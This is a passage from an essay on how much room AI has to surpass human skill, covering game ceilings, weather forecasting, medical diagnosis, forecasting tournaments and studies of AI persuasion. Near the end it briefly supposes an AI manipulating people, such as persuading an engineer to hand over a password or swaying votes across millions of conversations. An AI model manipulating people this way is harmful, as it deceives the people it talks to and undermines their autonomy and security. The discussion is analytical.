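Some tasks leave little room for improvement because people already do them almost perfectly. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, for example. Grace suggests that forks are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be.

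Other tasks leave little room for greater skill because improvement quickly becomes too difficult for anyone. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. More intelligence might improve the measurements and calculations, but each further day would be harder to gain than the last.

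Grace expects a lot of room for improvement in tasks where people use clumsy methods, such as mental arithmetic, where the speed of thought limits them, or where there are reasons to think the best possible performance is far beyond anything we have seen. Chess seems to be of the last kind. Leela kept exceeding what its developers had thought were the limits of play with missing pieces, even though top engines now draw so many of their ordinary games that they can look close to perfect.

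Contests are a special case, because being slightly better than an opponent can be enough to win, and both sides can always try to improve. But if both improve, they may end up no better off. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with trials ending much as they do now.

### Diagnosis, forecasting and persuasion

It is possible to diagnose illness much more accurately than the ordinary doctor does. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its system MAI-DxO, which it also describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36 per cent of the time.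 On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent.

The system's odds of being right on the hard cases were nearly nine times the physicians'. This fits Grace's point about clumsy methods, since no generalist can remember every rare disease or how it first appears. A team of specialists would presumably have done better than the generalists, and the study used written cases in which a right answer existed and the patient always cooperated. Even so, medicine selects very able people and trains them for years, so a gap this large is good evidence that human experts can be far from the best possible performance.

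In October 2025, AI models still trailed the best humans at forecasting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute tests models against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. From the trend, the institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. If they have, that is fast progress, but it is still far short of the lead that engines have over the best humans in chess.

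The score also shows why a large lead may be impossible. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. A forecaster who wrongly says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22. Perfect judgment improves the score by only 0.01, because the other 0.21 is due to chance. Nobody knows how much of world politics is due to chance, since an event that looks random to us may be predictable to a mind that notices more.

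Persuasion seems to fall in between. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4 online. When the model had basic personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater 64 per cent of the time, leaving out ties. In a game, that win rate would correspond to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Without the information, its advantage over humans was too small to distinguish from chance.

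Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4 in general, but their greater capability may not make them much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Each tenfold increase in training computation increased the shift in people's opinions by only about 1.6 percentage points. Training a model specifically to persuade had a considerably larger effect, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

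Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting and persuasion therefore still looks defensible, though the evidence on persuasion doesn't quite test it, because they were writing about getting people to act against their own interests. Changing someone's answer to a survey in a short chat is very different from convincing an engineer to hand over a password, and we know even less about what a machine could persuade someone to do after they had trusted it for years.

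A small advantage can also matter a great deal if an agent can use it often enough, as the gambler's ruin shows. Suppose an AI system changes one more vote per 50 conversations than a human campaigner would. Over 10 million conversations, that adds up to 200,000 votes, enough to decide a close national election. Most of that power would come from the ability to hold so many conversations, which a human campaign with access to the same kind of system would also have.
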